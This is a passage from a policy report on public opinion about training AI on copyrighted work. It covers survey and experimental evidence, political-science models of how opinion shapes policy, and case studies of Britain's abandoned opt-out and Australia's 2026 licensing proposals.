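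In December 2020, researchers asked 1,264 people to imagine that a guidebook publisher wanted the rights to a landscape photograph they had taken on their phone. The sample was made up of 718 members of the British public, 268 British professionals in creative sectors and 278 American ones. Each person chose between two contracts six times. The contracts offered £25 or £50, and varied whether the photographer kept the right to be credited and three economic rights, such as the right to make a different work from the photograph.

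Members of the British public picked a contract about 57 per cent of the time when it paid £50 and about 43 per cent when it paid £25. Losing the credit for their photograph put them off by about as much as losing the £25, so on average having their name on it was worth about £25 to them. British professionals valued the credit slightly more. Losing it lowered their chance of choosing a contract by 17 points, compared with 13 for the drop from £50 to £25, which would make the credit worth about £33 if each extra pound mattered equally. American professionals gave price more weight than British professionals.

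The creative professionals knew more about copyright and had signed more contracts than the public, but their preferences were similar. This is evidence against the idea that creative work gives people unusual values about credit.

The £25 figure shouldn't be applied to AI training. A guidebook prints the photographer's name beside the picture, where a future client might see it, whereas a developer that credited everyone in its training data would publish millions of names. One writer in the ALCS survey asked where the credit would go. Participants in the experiment also only imagined selling a casual photograph, and people may set a higher price on a novel. An earlier study cited by Kantorowicz and colleagues found that when real authors from several countries bargained over their moral rights, most were unwilling to trade the right to credit at all.

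### Self-interest or technical knowledge

Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may favour training without consent because AI jobs pay well and a permission rule could slow down their research and products. Practitioners may also know more about how much time and money it takes to track down owners. Loakman and Lin call for a better-informed public and more contact between practitioners and people outside the industry. Teaching the public how AI works should narrow the gap if knowledge is the main cause, but not if money is.

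The London survey is the best evidence that self-interest shapes views on AI training. Academics and industry researchers both understand how training works, but the industry researchers, who work for companies, were more in favour of training on any public data. Differences among the ALCS writers point the same way. Eighty-two per cent of journalists and scriptwriters were concerned about AI training on their work, compared with 68 per cent of academics, who mostly live on a salary and not on sales of their writing. The software engineer who would withdraw his consent once AI threatened his job was openly self-interested. Even in the AI art competition, where less was at stake, people overrated their own pictures when a prize depended on it.

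Self-interest can't explain why most people in every group object, though it seems to sway some at the margin. Most members of the public don't sell creative work and might gain from better AI, yet they side with creators. Most of Loakman and Lin's practitioners opposed a rule that would have helped their own field. Half of the American artists turned down money that the survey hypothetically offered them.

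The knowledge explanation has less support. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in technology and those who didn't, but that group had only about 64 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the experiment with the Sorolla imitations, explaining how the model learns made people more critical. Among the American artists, those who had used AI models were more likely to have mixed feelings. Thirty per cent of them called AI both a threat and a positive development, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

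Neither explanation accounts for people choosing their jobs partly because of their views. Someone who thinks that training on novels without permission is theft is less likely to join an AI company and more likely to leave one. Industry researchers could therefore be more permissive than academics even if their salaries had not changed their views.

Researchers could test these explanations separately. To test knowledge, they could explain training to a random half of a public sample and see whether their answers move towards the practitioners'. To test self-interest, they could ask a random half of practitioners about a rival company training on code they had written at home, and the other half about the company training on a novelist's book. Stricter answers from the first half would suggest self-interest. To test whether people choose jobs that match their views, researchers could survey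 computer science students before their first job and again a few years later.

Loakman and Lin's sample was easily large enough to detect a gap of 27 points, but these studies would need far more people. They would need about 1,100 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the London survey's 5-point gap, between 20 and 25 per cent.

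## Judging when public opinion becomes policy

Most people in every group researchers have surveyed, including AI practitioners, object to companies training AI on other people's work without asking. Governments often don't adopt the policies that majorities of that size want. Political scientists, mostly in the United States, have studied for decades when governments do, and their findings give some basis for a forecast about AI training.

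### How often majorities get their way

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two matched to a considerable degree, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient, meaning that it mattered to people more than other issues did, for instance when they voted. Page and Shapiro also found that opinion affected policy more than the reverse, though they warned against assuming that American government always follows the public.

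Opinion on AI training clearly meets only one of these conditions. It is stable, since British answers to YouGov's question barely changed over 17 months. But governments have had no large change to follow, because most people with a view already sided with creators when pollsters began asking in 2024. Page and Shapiro's result therefore gives little reason to expect new laws unless the issue becomes salient.

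Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether Americans favoured a proposed change in federal policy, then checked whether each change happened within four years. Changes favoured by a narrow majority happened about 30 per cent of the time, and even those favoured by 80 per cent happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

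If 78 per cent of Americans wanted a new permission rule, the record suggests they would have a slightly less than even chance of getting it. The 78 per cent in RedBridge's Australian poll were in a better position because they wanted to keep an existing rule, and Gilens and Page found that majorities who oppose a change usually get their way.

They attribute this to American institutions, such as the two chambers of Congress and rules that let a minority stop a bill. A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons faces fewer obstacles, so 43 per cent may be too low for Britain. The figure may be too high for a technical copyright rule in any country, because pollsters tend to ask about issues that people have heard of.

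### Whether the public has influence of its own

A policy can match majority opinion without being caused by it, because powerful people may have wanted the same policy. Gilens and Page tested this by including the views of middle-income people, affluent people and organised interest groups in one statistical model. With the other two held neutral, the chance of a policy change stayed at about 30 per cent whether few or many middle-income people favoured it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent as support among the affluent increased from one in five to four in five. It was 16 per cent when five interest groups strongly opposed a change and 47 per cent when interest groups strongly favoured it.

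Critics disputed the conclusion that ordinary people have almost no influence. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) questioned the causal claim because affluent and average Americans mostly want the same things. Gilens (2015) replied to a related criticism by Cornell political scientist Peter Enns in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. He argued that people are not influential if they get their way only when the affluent happen to agree with them.

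Enns returned to the argument in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), which examines the method, from Gilens's earlier work, of keeping only the policies on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns created 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups had the same influence, 0.164 on the model's scale, and applied the method to them. The resulting estimates of influence were about zero (−0.01) for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

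The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two sets of cases disappears when the sets are combined. Greater support from the poor made adoption more likely both among policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did and among policies that the affluent liked less. But the policies that the affluent liked more passed more often and tended to have less support among the poor, so combining the two sets hid the trend.

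Enns argues that the 2014 article, which used a different method, can't settle the matter either, because middle-income and affluent people have almost identical views (a correlation of 0.94). Treating the public as one group, he finds that policy followed public opinion (a coefficient of 3.11) at least as closely as it followed business groups (2.37), with no statistically significant difference between them. Enns also works for the polling firm Verasight, which benefits if opinion matters, but he published his data and code so others can check the result.

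On AI training, it may not matter much who is right about the affluent. Support for making companies tell the government how they trained their AI was highest among the most educated Americans, and education tends to go with income, so affluent Americans are probably at least as keen on stricter rules as everyone else. This inference doesn't extend to the owners of AI companies, because the "affluent" in this research had household incomes of about $146,000. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated"* (2026), a blog exchange, Enns and the statistician Andrew Gelman agree that such data provide no information about the truly rich.

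Both sides agree that interest groups matter, and Gilens and Page's measure of them can be applied to AI training. They counted the groups on each side, giving half weight to groups with only a mild view, and calculated

alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

Suppose five technology groups strongly oppose a permission rule and no organised group supports it. The alignment is ln 1 − ln 6 = −1.79, which gives the rule the 16 per cent chance mentioned above. If one creators' group supports the rule, the alignment rises to −1.10 and the chance to about 20 per cent. With four such groups, the alignment is −0.18 and the chance about 28 per cent. Because the alignment is logarithmic, the first few groups on a side change it most. The numbers of groups are invented, and the 20 and 28 per cent are interpolated from Gilens and Page's published results.

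The formula counts groups and ignores their money, so it overstates creators' influence. But Gilens and Page found that the average business group had no more influence than the average membership group. Business had more influence overall because about twice as many business groups as membership groups took part in each dispute.

### Demand for rules as a thermostat

A household thermostat calls for heat only while the room is colder than the chosen temperature. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, models public demand in the same way:

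R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about defence and five areas of social spending, and found that public support for further increases fell when Congress set aside more money. He expects this pattern where policy is clear and salient, because people have to know roughly what the government has done. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka say television and newspaper coverage gives people a good enough signal of this.

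Suppose the strictness of AI data rules is measured from 0, where companies may train on anything, to 10, where they must get permission and pay for every work, and the public prefers 7. In a country with an opt-out rule at 3, the demand for stricter rules is the difference, 4. If the government adds a disclosure rule and a collective licence that together bring the level to 6, demand falls to 1, although many creators still want a veto. A modest law can therefore reduce public pressure on AI companies. In a country that already has a permission rule at 7, demand is zero until a minister creates opposition by proposing a move to 3, which raises demand to 4.

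The model probably works less well for AI training than for defence spending, because people react to the rules they think exist. Americans who told YouGov that AI companies usually have permission to use training data have little reason to demand a rule requiring it. In the United States, how much protection the law actually gives also depends on court rulings about fair use, which most people don't follow. Demand for regulation may therefore stay flat for years and then rise quickly after a scandal, even though no law has changed.

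### Who pays, who is organised and who decides

The economist Mancur Olson explained that large groups with a shared interest often fail to organise because each member would gain only a little and would get the benefit whether or not they helped. People whose photographs or chatbot conversations end up in training data are in this position. Each has lost something small and hard to notice, so few will join a campaign over it.

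Individual creators have more to lose, and many belonged to an organisation, such as ALCS, before generative AI existed. This fits one of Olson's exceptions, in which a group formed for another purpose can lobby as a by-product. There are few AI companies, and each has a lot at stake, so they don't have Olson's collective action problem.

In the copyright dispute, both sides are organised, and each can try to recruit the rest of the public. In disputes over personal data, organised companies face millions of mostly unorganised people. Olson's theory predicts that creators will win more protection than ordinary users, unless an existing privacy regulator acts for the users.

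The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people notice it. If so, AI companies should do best on details, such as the definition of a "summary" of training data or the technical standard for an opt-out, and worst when a famous singer makes the dispute front-page news. Creators' groups therefore gain from publicity even when it changes nobody's opinion.

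Which side benefits from inaction depends on the legal default. Creators can win by preventing change where the law requires permission for training, and AI companies can do the same where an exception or a court ruling allows training without permission.

The influence of public opinion also depends on who makes the decision. Legislators need votes, so it can affect them directly. A ministry can drop a proposal without a vote, but it hears mostly from people who answer consultations, and organised groups are good at submitting responses. Judges are supposed to apply the law regardless of public opinion. Gilens and Page left out Supreme Court rulings because the process might be quite different, so their success rates can't predict the outcome of a fair use case, although they may help predict whether Congress would change the law afterwards.

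Lax and Phillips studied the "democratic deficit" in American states, the mismatch between what a state's majority wants and the state's policy, on 39 policy questions. Hare and Monogan re-examined seven of them, all about immigration or health, and found that the mismatch shrank between 2008 and 2014. A government that ignores a majority now may therefore follow it later, but seven issues in two areas are thin evidence about copyright, which is mainly federal law in the United States.

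### How much AI mattered to voters in 2026

Researchers usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing their country. The answers reflect both how much people care about an issue and how badly it is going, so someone who cares deeply about schools may not name them in a year when schools are doing well. Questions that ask people to rate one worry at a time, as Talbot Mills's did, are even less useful, because respondents don't have to say which issues matter less to them.

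Campaign advertising is better evidence, because campaigns pay for it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that advertisements in 136 federal and state governors' races in the 2026 US midterm elections called for holding technology companies to account. By some estimates, campaigns spent $60 million on these advertisements, or about $440,000 per race. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the technology industry, so its claim that Democrats have found a winning message should be treated with some caution, but the rise is too large to be explained by differences in which advertisements were counted.

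The advertisements mostly linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to political corruption. Others attacked AI's role in denying health cover, called for a pause on data centres or promised to protect children. Copyright and payment for creators are not among the themes described in Tech Oversight's introduction. American candidates evidently thought campaigning on AI could win votes, but apparently didn't think the use of creative work to train it would.

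*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) separates AI's part in the campaign from its part in voters' decisions. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives AI more weight, reporting that anger about data centres helped shape key races. Both can be right, since an issue can change what candidates talk about without changing many votes.

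Industry money achieved little, at least in the general election. Super PACs are US campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* describes one, Leading the Future, as industry-backed and worth $100 million. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. An opposing group called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats did far better than almost anyone had predicted, even in states long considered unwinnable for them, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway.

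The ballot measures are clearer evidence, because people voted on the issue itself. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the centres. Some imposed bans, and others temporary halts or financial conditions. Voters can therefore produce strict rules quickly when a cost falls on their own town and they make the decision themselves. However, none of these measures was about training data, and training on a novel doesn't impose a local cost such as a higher electricity bill.

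### A hypothetical majority that cares little

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 78 per cent support a permission rule and 22 per cent oppose it. Two per cent of supporters and 10 per cent of opponents rank the rule as their top issue and will vote for whichever candidate agrees with them. Everyone else votes on other issues. These figures are invented, although the 78 per cent matches RedBridge's result.

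A candidate who backs the rule gains 1,560 votes from the 2 per cent of its 78,000 supporters who put the issue first. A candidate who opposes it gains 2,200 votes from the 10 per cent of its 22,000 opponents who do the same. Backing the rule therefore leaves a candidate 640 votes worse off, even though more than three-quarters of the district supports it. The result would change if the share of opponents who put the issue first fell below about 7 per cent (1,560 / 22,000), or if a scandal raised the share among supporters from 2 to 3 per cent, which would bring in 2,340 votes. A one-point rise would hardly show in most polls.

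The real numbers probably favour creators more than this. In RedBridge's poll only 9 per cent wanted to change the law, and the rest took no side. More than 17 per cent of 9,000 opponents would have to put the issue first to outnumber the 1,560. The people most likely to vote on AI training are probably creators, who are mostly on the majority's side. Those who care most about looser rules are largely companies, which can't vote but can lobby, donate and threaten to invest elsewhere. Polls of voters don't measure how strongly companies care.

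### Five outcomes and a hypothesis

"The government responded to public opinion" could mean anything from a speech to a fine. These five outcomes are easier to check.

| Outcome | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A minister, government or party leader publicly takes the creators' side | A promise to consult |
| Blocked reform | A government withdraws, or a legislature rejects, a formal proposal to loosen the rules | A proposal that is only delayed |
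| Bill introduced | Someone puts a stricter rule before the legislature | A petition or discussion paper |
| Law passed | A stricter rule becomes binding | A voluntary code |
| Law enforced | A regulator or court applies the rule to a company, which has to pay or change what it does | An investigation with no result |

Policy outcomes don't fall on a single scale. A blocked reform leaves the law unchanged, yet it may burden developers more than a bill that never reaches a vote. A government can also pass a strict law and not enforce it, which leaves companies much of their freedom.

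Gilens and Page allowed four years for a policy to change after a poll and found that most changes came within two. The first polls on AI training date from early 2024, so by that standard a country that had passed no law on it by December 2026 would still have more than a year to do so.

The success rates, the thermostat and the importance of the legal default all suggest the hypothesis that public opinion blocks looser rules on AI data use more easily than it produces stricter ones. Interest groups also oppose change more often than they support it. Of the proposals on which at least one group took a position, the groups that did so were mostly opposed in 55 per cent of cases and mostly in favour in 36 per cent.

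Some blocked reforms would be poor evidence for the hypothesis. In Gilens and Page's model, about 70 per cent of proposed changes failed regardless of what ordinary people thought, so a government may drop a copyright reform for reasons unrelated to public opinion. The evidence would be stronger if a government had committed itself to looser rules, met visible public opposition, and given that opposition as its reason for retreating. Even then, it may be impossible to separate the public's influence from that of the creators' groups that organised the protest.

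The hypothesis would be wrong if governments often loosened rules against the wishes of clear majorities, or if they passed and enforced stricter rules about as readily as they abandoned looser ones. One possible counterexample is the US executive order against state AI rules, which *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes as a challenge to voters in both Democratic and Republican states. The data centre measures may be another, because voters got stricter rules almost everywhere they were asked.

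## Testing the prediction in the United Kingdom and Australia

Britain and Australia both test the hypothesis that public opinion blocks looser rules on AI data use more easily than it produces stricter ones. In each country, companies need permission for most commercial training on copyrighted work, and in nearly every poll, more people side with creators than with AI companies. Each government has considered replacing the permission rule with an opt-out. The British government abandoned that plan in March 2026, while the Australian government was still considering two versions of it in late November.

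### The British opt-out

In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on four options for copyright and AI: leave the law as it was, require a licence for all training, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception with an opt-out for rights holders and some rules on disclosure. Ministers preferred the opt-out, hoping to balance the interests of rights holders and AI developers. Many well-known rights holders ran a "well-coordinated campaign" against it, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that Paul McCartney and Elton John fought the plan.

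The consultation closed in February 2025 with just over 11,500 responses, 10,112 of them through an online survey. The science department (DSIT) published the results that December in its progress statement, *Copyright and artificial intelligence*. Of those who answered online, 88 per cent wanted licences to be required in all cases, 7 per cent wanted no change, only 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option, and 0.5 per cent chose the broad exception. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) quotes Ellie Peers of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, who wanted the government to enforce copyright instead of weakening it.

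The 88 per cent doesn't measure British opinion, although template letters are only a small part of the reason. Mishcon de Reya counts about 3,000 of them. Even if all of them had come through the online survey and asked for licences, removing them would lower the figure only to about 83 per cent.

The bigger distortion comes from who chose to reply. In University College London's survey, a fifth of the British public would let companies train on any publicly available data, but only 3.5 per cent of the consultation's online respondents chose either kind of exception. If both figures are right, opponents of an exception were roughly seven times as likely to respond as people who would accept one. This is only a rough estimate because the survey and the consultation asked different questions. The consultation is better than most polls at showing who cares enough to fill in a long government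 form, and in Britain those people overwhelmingly sided with creators.

### The House of Lords and the March 2026 report

While officials read the responses, members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, tried to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. They proposed adding this requirement to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other matters. The Lords voted for versions of the requirement several times in 2025, and each time the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove it.

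The Lords eventually gave way in return for a smaller concession. Section 135 of the resulting Act required ministers to publish an economic assessment of the options, and section 136 required a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes the report as part of a compromise over transparency. Ministers had nine months from 19 June 2025 to publish (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). They did so on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

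In the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers wrote that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". They attributed this change to the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid developments in the AI industry and in other countries' laws. They named no replacement. They promised to gather more evidence and not to reform copyright until they were confident that the reform would work for the economy and the public.

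Creators gained little else from the report. Most respondents wanted AI developers to disclose their training sources, but the government instead offered to work with industry on best practice that might inform a later law. It also decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026 the government replied to Phelan's petition for a legal duty to disclose training data. It said it was still considering the idea as part of a review of how creators can control their work online, and would change the law only if the change was workable. The government replies to any petition with more than 10,000 signatures. After the reply was posted, this one had 10,463, about a tenth of the number at which Parliament considers a debate. More writers than that answered the ALCS survey in 2024, which suggests that few people outside the creative industries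 had taken up the cause.

In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to ask a minister who was now in charge of AI and copyright after a reorganisation of departments. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would publish the review of creator control and when it would start a consultation on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or face. The consultation was originally due that summer.

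Courts may still change the legal position without a new law. Getty Images, a picture agency, failed to persuade the High Court that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had infringed its copyright in the UK. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal, but according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, even a win would leave some questions open.

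### Why the British government retreated

General public opinion can't explain the timing of the policy change. British answers to YouGov's question barely moved between October 2024 and March 2026, yet the government dropped its preferred policy in that period. In the overview of their report, ministers discussed the consultation at length and cited no opinion polls. Freshwater's poll for the technology industry, which put supporters of AI-friendly reform 14 points ahead, came out five weeks before the government abandoned the policy and had no visible effect.

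Public opinion may still have mattered indirectly. Ministers could have dismissed the consultation responses as the work of an interest group if polls had shown a clear majority for the opt-out, but the polls on payment and permission did not.

There is better evidence that organised creators had influence. Rights holders and the creative industries supplied most of the responses, and ministers gave the strong views in those responses as their first reason. This evidence is only moderate, because a government that wants to drop a troublesome policy has an incentive to say that it is listening to objections.

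Creators thought the opt-out gave away too much, but it also had little support in the AI and research sectors. Some respondents from those sectors complained that it would be more restrictive than other countries' rules and so wouldn't make Britain competitive. By Gilens and Page's measure of interest groups, its chances would be poor even without public opposition.

The Lords failed to secure a disclosure duty, but they did impose a deadline. Without section 136, ministers could have left the consultation unresolved for another year while still stating a preference for the opt-out. The deadline forced them to defend or drop the opt-out when most respondents opposed it.

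Investment was a weak argument for copyright reform. In their report, ministers doubted that reform would bring significant AI investment to Britain, or that any such investment would bring large benefits. Their economic assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illustrates the likely costs and benefits and lists areas where more evidence is needed, so ministers had no firm estimate of the benefits to weigh against creators' losses.

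In a little over a year, Britain saw one attempt to tighten the rules and one to loosen them, and both failed. Creators' allies had strong support for disclosure, but it required the government to act, and the government refused. Blocking the opt-out only required the government to drop its plan, which it did. The hypothesis predicts this pattern.

Inertia would produce the same pattern, since most proposed changes in Gilens and Page's American data failed whatever the public thought. But British ministers with a large majority in the Commons can usually pass what they prefer, so a government giving up its own stated preference is more surprising than a bill failing in the US Congress. Fully separating the effect of public opinion from inertia would require a case in which the public wanted looser rules and the government still dropped them.

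### Australia rules out an exception and keeps talking

The Australian government initially sided with creators. In August 2025 its economic advisory body, the Productivity Commission, raised the possibility of a copyright exception for text and data mining. On 26 October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out such an exception, saying this would give Australian creators certainty.

She did not rule out other changes. On the same day the government announced talks on a paid collective licence for AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025). Mallesons' *Creators first* adds two topics, a cheaper forum for small copyright claims and the legal status of material that AI produces. The consultation paper that followed set out three licensing options, and submissions were due by 11 December 2025, according to Thomson Geer.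 Capital Brief's *Labor to hear from OpenAI, Microsoft, News Corp* reports that more than 70 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google and News Corp, took part in a later round of talks. Interest groups on both sides were therefore included in the talks, while ordinary Australians could take part only by writing a submission.

AI companies also lobbied ministers directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, in April 2026. Briefing notes released under freedom of information law show that Amodei had asked to discuss obstacles to AI training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform" (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*). By July AI companies were proposing a fund for creators (So, 2026, *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*).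 Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange.

On 2 July, APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, took a delegation of creators to Parliament House to talk to the arts minister, Tony Burke. AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations* (2026) reports that their open letter had more than 7,000 signatures. Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026) and Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws* both report that the governing Labor Party was split, with ministers disagreeing about how much to concede to attract data centres.

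### "Theft" in July, an opt-out in September

On 15 July the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in a speech at the University of Sydney that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including control over the price. "Anything less, is theft," he added. *Australia vs. AI* (Manfredi, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs". AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) presented the speech as a promise of stronger law. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) was more cautious, noting that copyright reform remained unresolved.

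Two months later, independent senator David Pocock presented the Senate with screenshots of a confidential government consultation document, "AI on Australian Terms", which contained two proposals. Under either one, creators would have to "digitally protect" their work to keep it out of AI training, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). The table compares the proposals with current law, using details from Information Age and from EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026).

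| | Current Australian law | Licensing quota | Central fund or collective licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may a company train on a work? | When the owner agrees | Once it has signed enough deals with other owners | Once it has paid the scheme |
| How does an owner refuse? | By doing nothing | By protecting the work digitally | By protecting the work digitally |
| What does an owner who does nothing receive? | Nothing, but the company may not use the work | Nothing | A share of the payments |

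For example, a photographer in Brisbane might post pictures on her own website and belong to no collecting society. Today a company needs her permission to train on them in Australia. Under the quota, it could sign deals with large picture agencies and news publishers, then use her pictures for free if she hadn't protected them. The slides don't give the size of the quota, so it's unclear how many deals would be enough. The collective scheme would treat her better, because a society would license her pictures along with its members' work, an arrangement called extended collective licensing, and she could claim a share of the fee.

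Neither version meets the standard that Albanese set in July. The photographer could still block her pictures if the technical protection worked, but she would not control their price. Pocock accused the government of telling the public one thing and proposing another in private.

Rowland replied on 29 September that the government was looking at a wide range of approaches, favoured voluntary licensing, and was not pursuing a broad text and data mining exception. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan exactly that, "with an opt-out bolted on". They disagree partly over what counts as "broad". The exception would require a company to sign deals or pay before training, which Britain's preferred option did not. But for a photographer who does nothing, the quota would have the same result as the British opt-out.

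### What the data centres are worth

AI companies linked their request to investment. Ann O'Leary of OpenAI reportedly told *The Australian* that the company couldn't discuss training models locally until it got past the "gating problem" of copyright. Anthropic tied a $21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. The article also reports Pocock's allegation that, under a cabinet-level proposal, companies would get a copyright carve-out in return for investing at least $50 billion in data centres and paying roughly $350 million a year into a fund for creators. The government rejected that description. These sums are presumably in Australian dollars.

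On Pocock's figures, the fund would total $3.5 billion over ten years, 7 per cent of the promised investment. That comparison makes the deal look better than it is, because it counts the whole $50 billion as dependent on copyright. Companies use data centres both to train models and to run them for customers, and only training in Australia raises the copyright problem. In September Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, for part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland, although the law had not changed. It is expected to run its Claude models there, not train them. OpenAI had signed up as a customer for another Australian data centre a year earlier.

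The reform might bring Australia extra investment in AI training, but some data centres are coming anyway. Investment totals, including the $150 billion that Australia might attract over the next decade, don't separate the extra investment from what would come without the reform. The Australian government's consultation paper warned that unclear or heavy requirements could send projects to other countries. That is plausible, but British ministers studied a similar claim and found the evidence too weak to rely on.

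Rod Sims, a former chairman of Australia's competition regulator, criticised the reform on different grounds in November. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports his warning that Australia could become a "tax haven" for AI companies, giving them what they could not get in the United States. Sims has some authority on the subject because he led the creation of a code that made Google and Meta pay Australian news companies $1 billion.

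Sims's comparison with the United States is too simple. A US judge has ruled that training on lawfully bought books can be fair use, and the British report lists the United States, the European Union and Japan as places where training without a licence is lawful, or arguably lawful, under certain conditions. He argues more convincingly that AI companies could negotiate if they had to, since supermarkets deal with more suppliers than AI companies seem willing to. Direct negotiation works for publishers and record labels but less well for millions of photographers and bloggers, a problem that a collective licence tries to solve.

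Sims also said that foreign rights holders might challenge the reform under Australia's constitution, which requires the federal parliament to provide "just terms" when it acquires property. The quota looks more vulnerable to such a challenge than the collective scheme, because the photographer would get nothing for her pictures.

### The campaigns of October and November

Protest grew after Pocock released the slides, and much of it came from abroad. On 19 October News/Media Alliance (2026) published a letter to Albanese from rights holders around the world, who called the proposals a data mining exception "in all but name". Three days later all 23 members of a British coalition signed their own letter, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) quoted Albanese's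 "theft" statement back to him. Foreign publishers and songwriters can't vote in Australia, but Australian rules could cover their work, and other governments might copy an Australian exception.

In November APRA, the songwriters' half of APRA AMCOS, launched a campaign called "Not theirs to take", which asked people to sign a petition and write to their members of parliament. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) lists the Australian Society of Authors, *The Guardian* and ARIA among its supporters. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank that opposes the reform. *The Guardian* also reported on Labor's split over copyright, so that coverage comes from a supporter of the campaign.

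ARIA, the record labels' body, had already paid for the RedBridge poll in which 78 per cent of Australians wanted to keep the permission requirement. The poll measures general opinion, but people heard about it because ARIA publicised it. The public's view therefore reached ministers partly through the creators' lobby, and it is impossible to say how much notice ministers would have taken of it otherwise.

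By late November the government had not backed down and was continuing talks, having closed public submissions on 9 October. No draft law had appeared by 2 November. Albanese had said in July that he expected to legislate wider AI standards early in 2027. Anthropic told a parliamentary committee that it understood the government to be considering "some sort of conditional approval", which is close to a permission written into law with conditions attached.

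### Who has influence in Australia

General opinion did not keep the opt-out off the government's agenda. In January 2026 Talbot Mills found that 72 per cent of Australians were concerned about copyright and AI training, but ministers still drafted two proposals that would let companies train by default. Opinion seems to have had more effect on how the government presented the proposals. The document's key principles include "compensation" and "control", Rowland used the word "exception" only to deny that she wanted a broad one, and the government withheld the details. These choices suggest that ministers expected an openly looser rule to be unpopular.

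The public may also be less opposed to the central fund than the creators' organisations are. The international rights holders object to both extended collective licensing and the quota, while Talbot Mills's focus groups liked a scheme similar to the fund, a capped fee that a central body would share among artists. RedBridge's 78 per cent doesn't rule this out, because that poll offered no payment scheme, but the focus groups were too small to show what a majority would accept. If ministers choose the fund, they might be overruling the creators' organisations more than the voters.

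Creators have some electoral weight in Albanese's own seat of Grayndler, an inner-Sydney district where 10 per cent of local workers are in cultural and creative jobs, compared with 4.2 per cent nationally. EconoTimes, retelling a *Guardian* report, names a designer and an author there who were angry about the opt-out. They spoke for themselves and not for a formal campaign, so their anger suggests that feeling might run high in the district but doesn't measure local opinion.

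The upper house may matter more in Australia than it did in Britain. The Lords can normally only delay a government bill, while the elected Australian Senate can reject one outright. Labor does not have a majority there, so it would need votes from other parties. By mid-September, the opposition's shadow attorney-general, the Greens' arts spokesperson and Pocock had all attacked the proposals. Pocock had also used the Senate to make them public. E. E. Schattschneider's theory is that business does best when few people are watching. It would predict trouble for the companies once the proposals were public, and the campaigns did grow.

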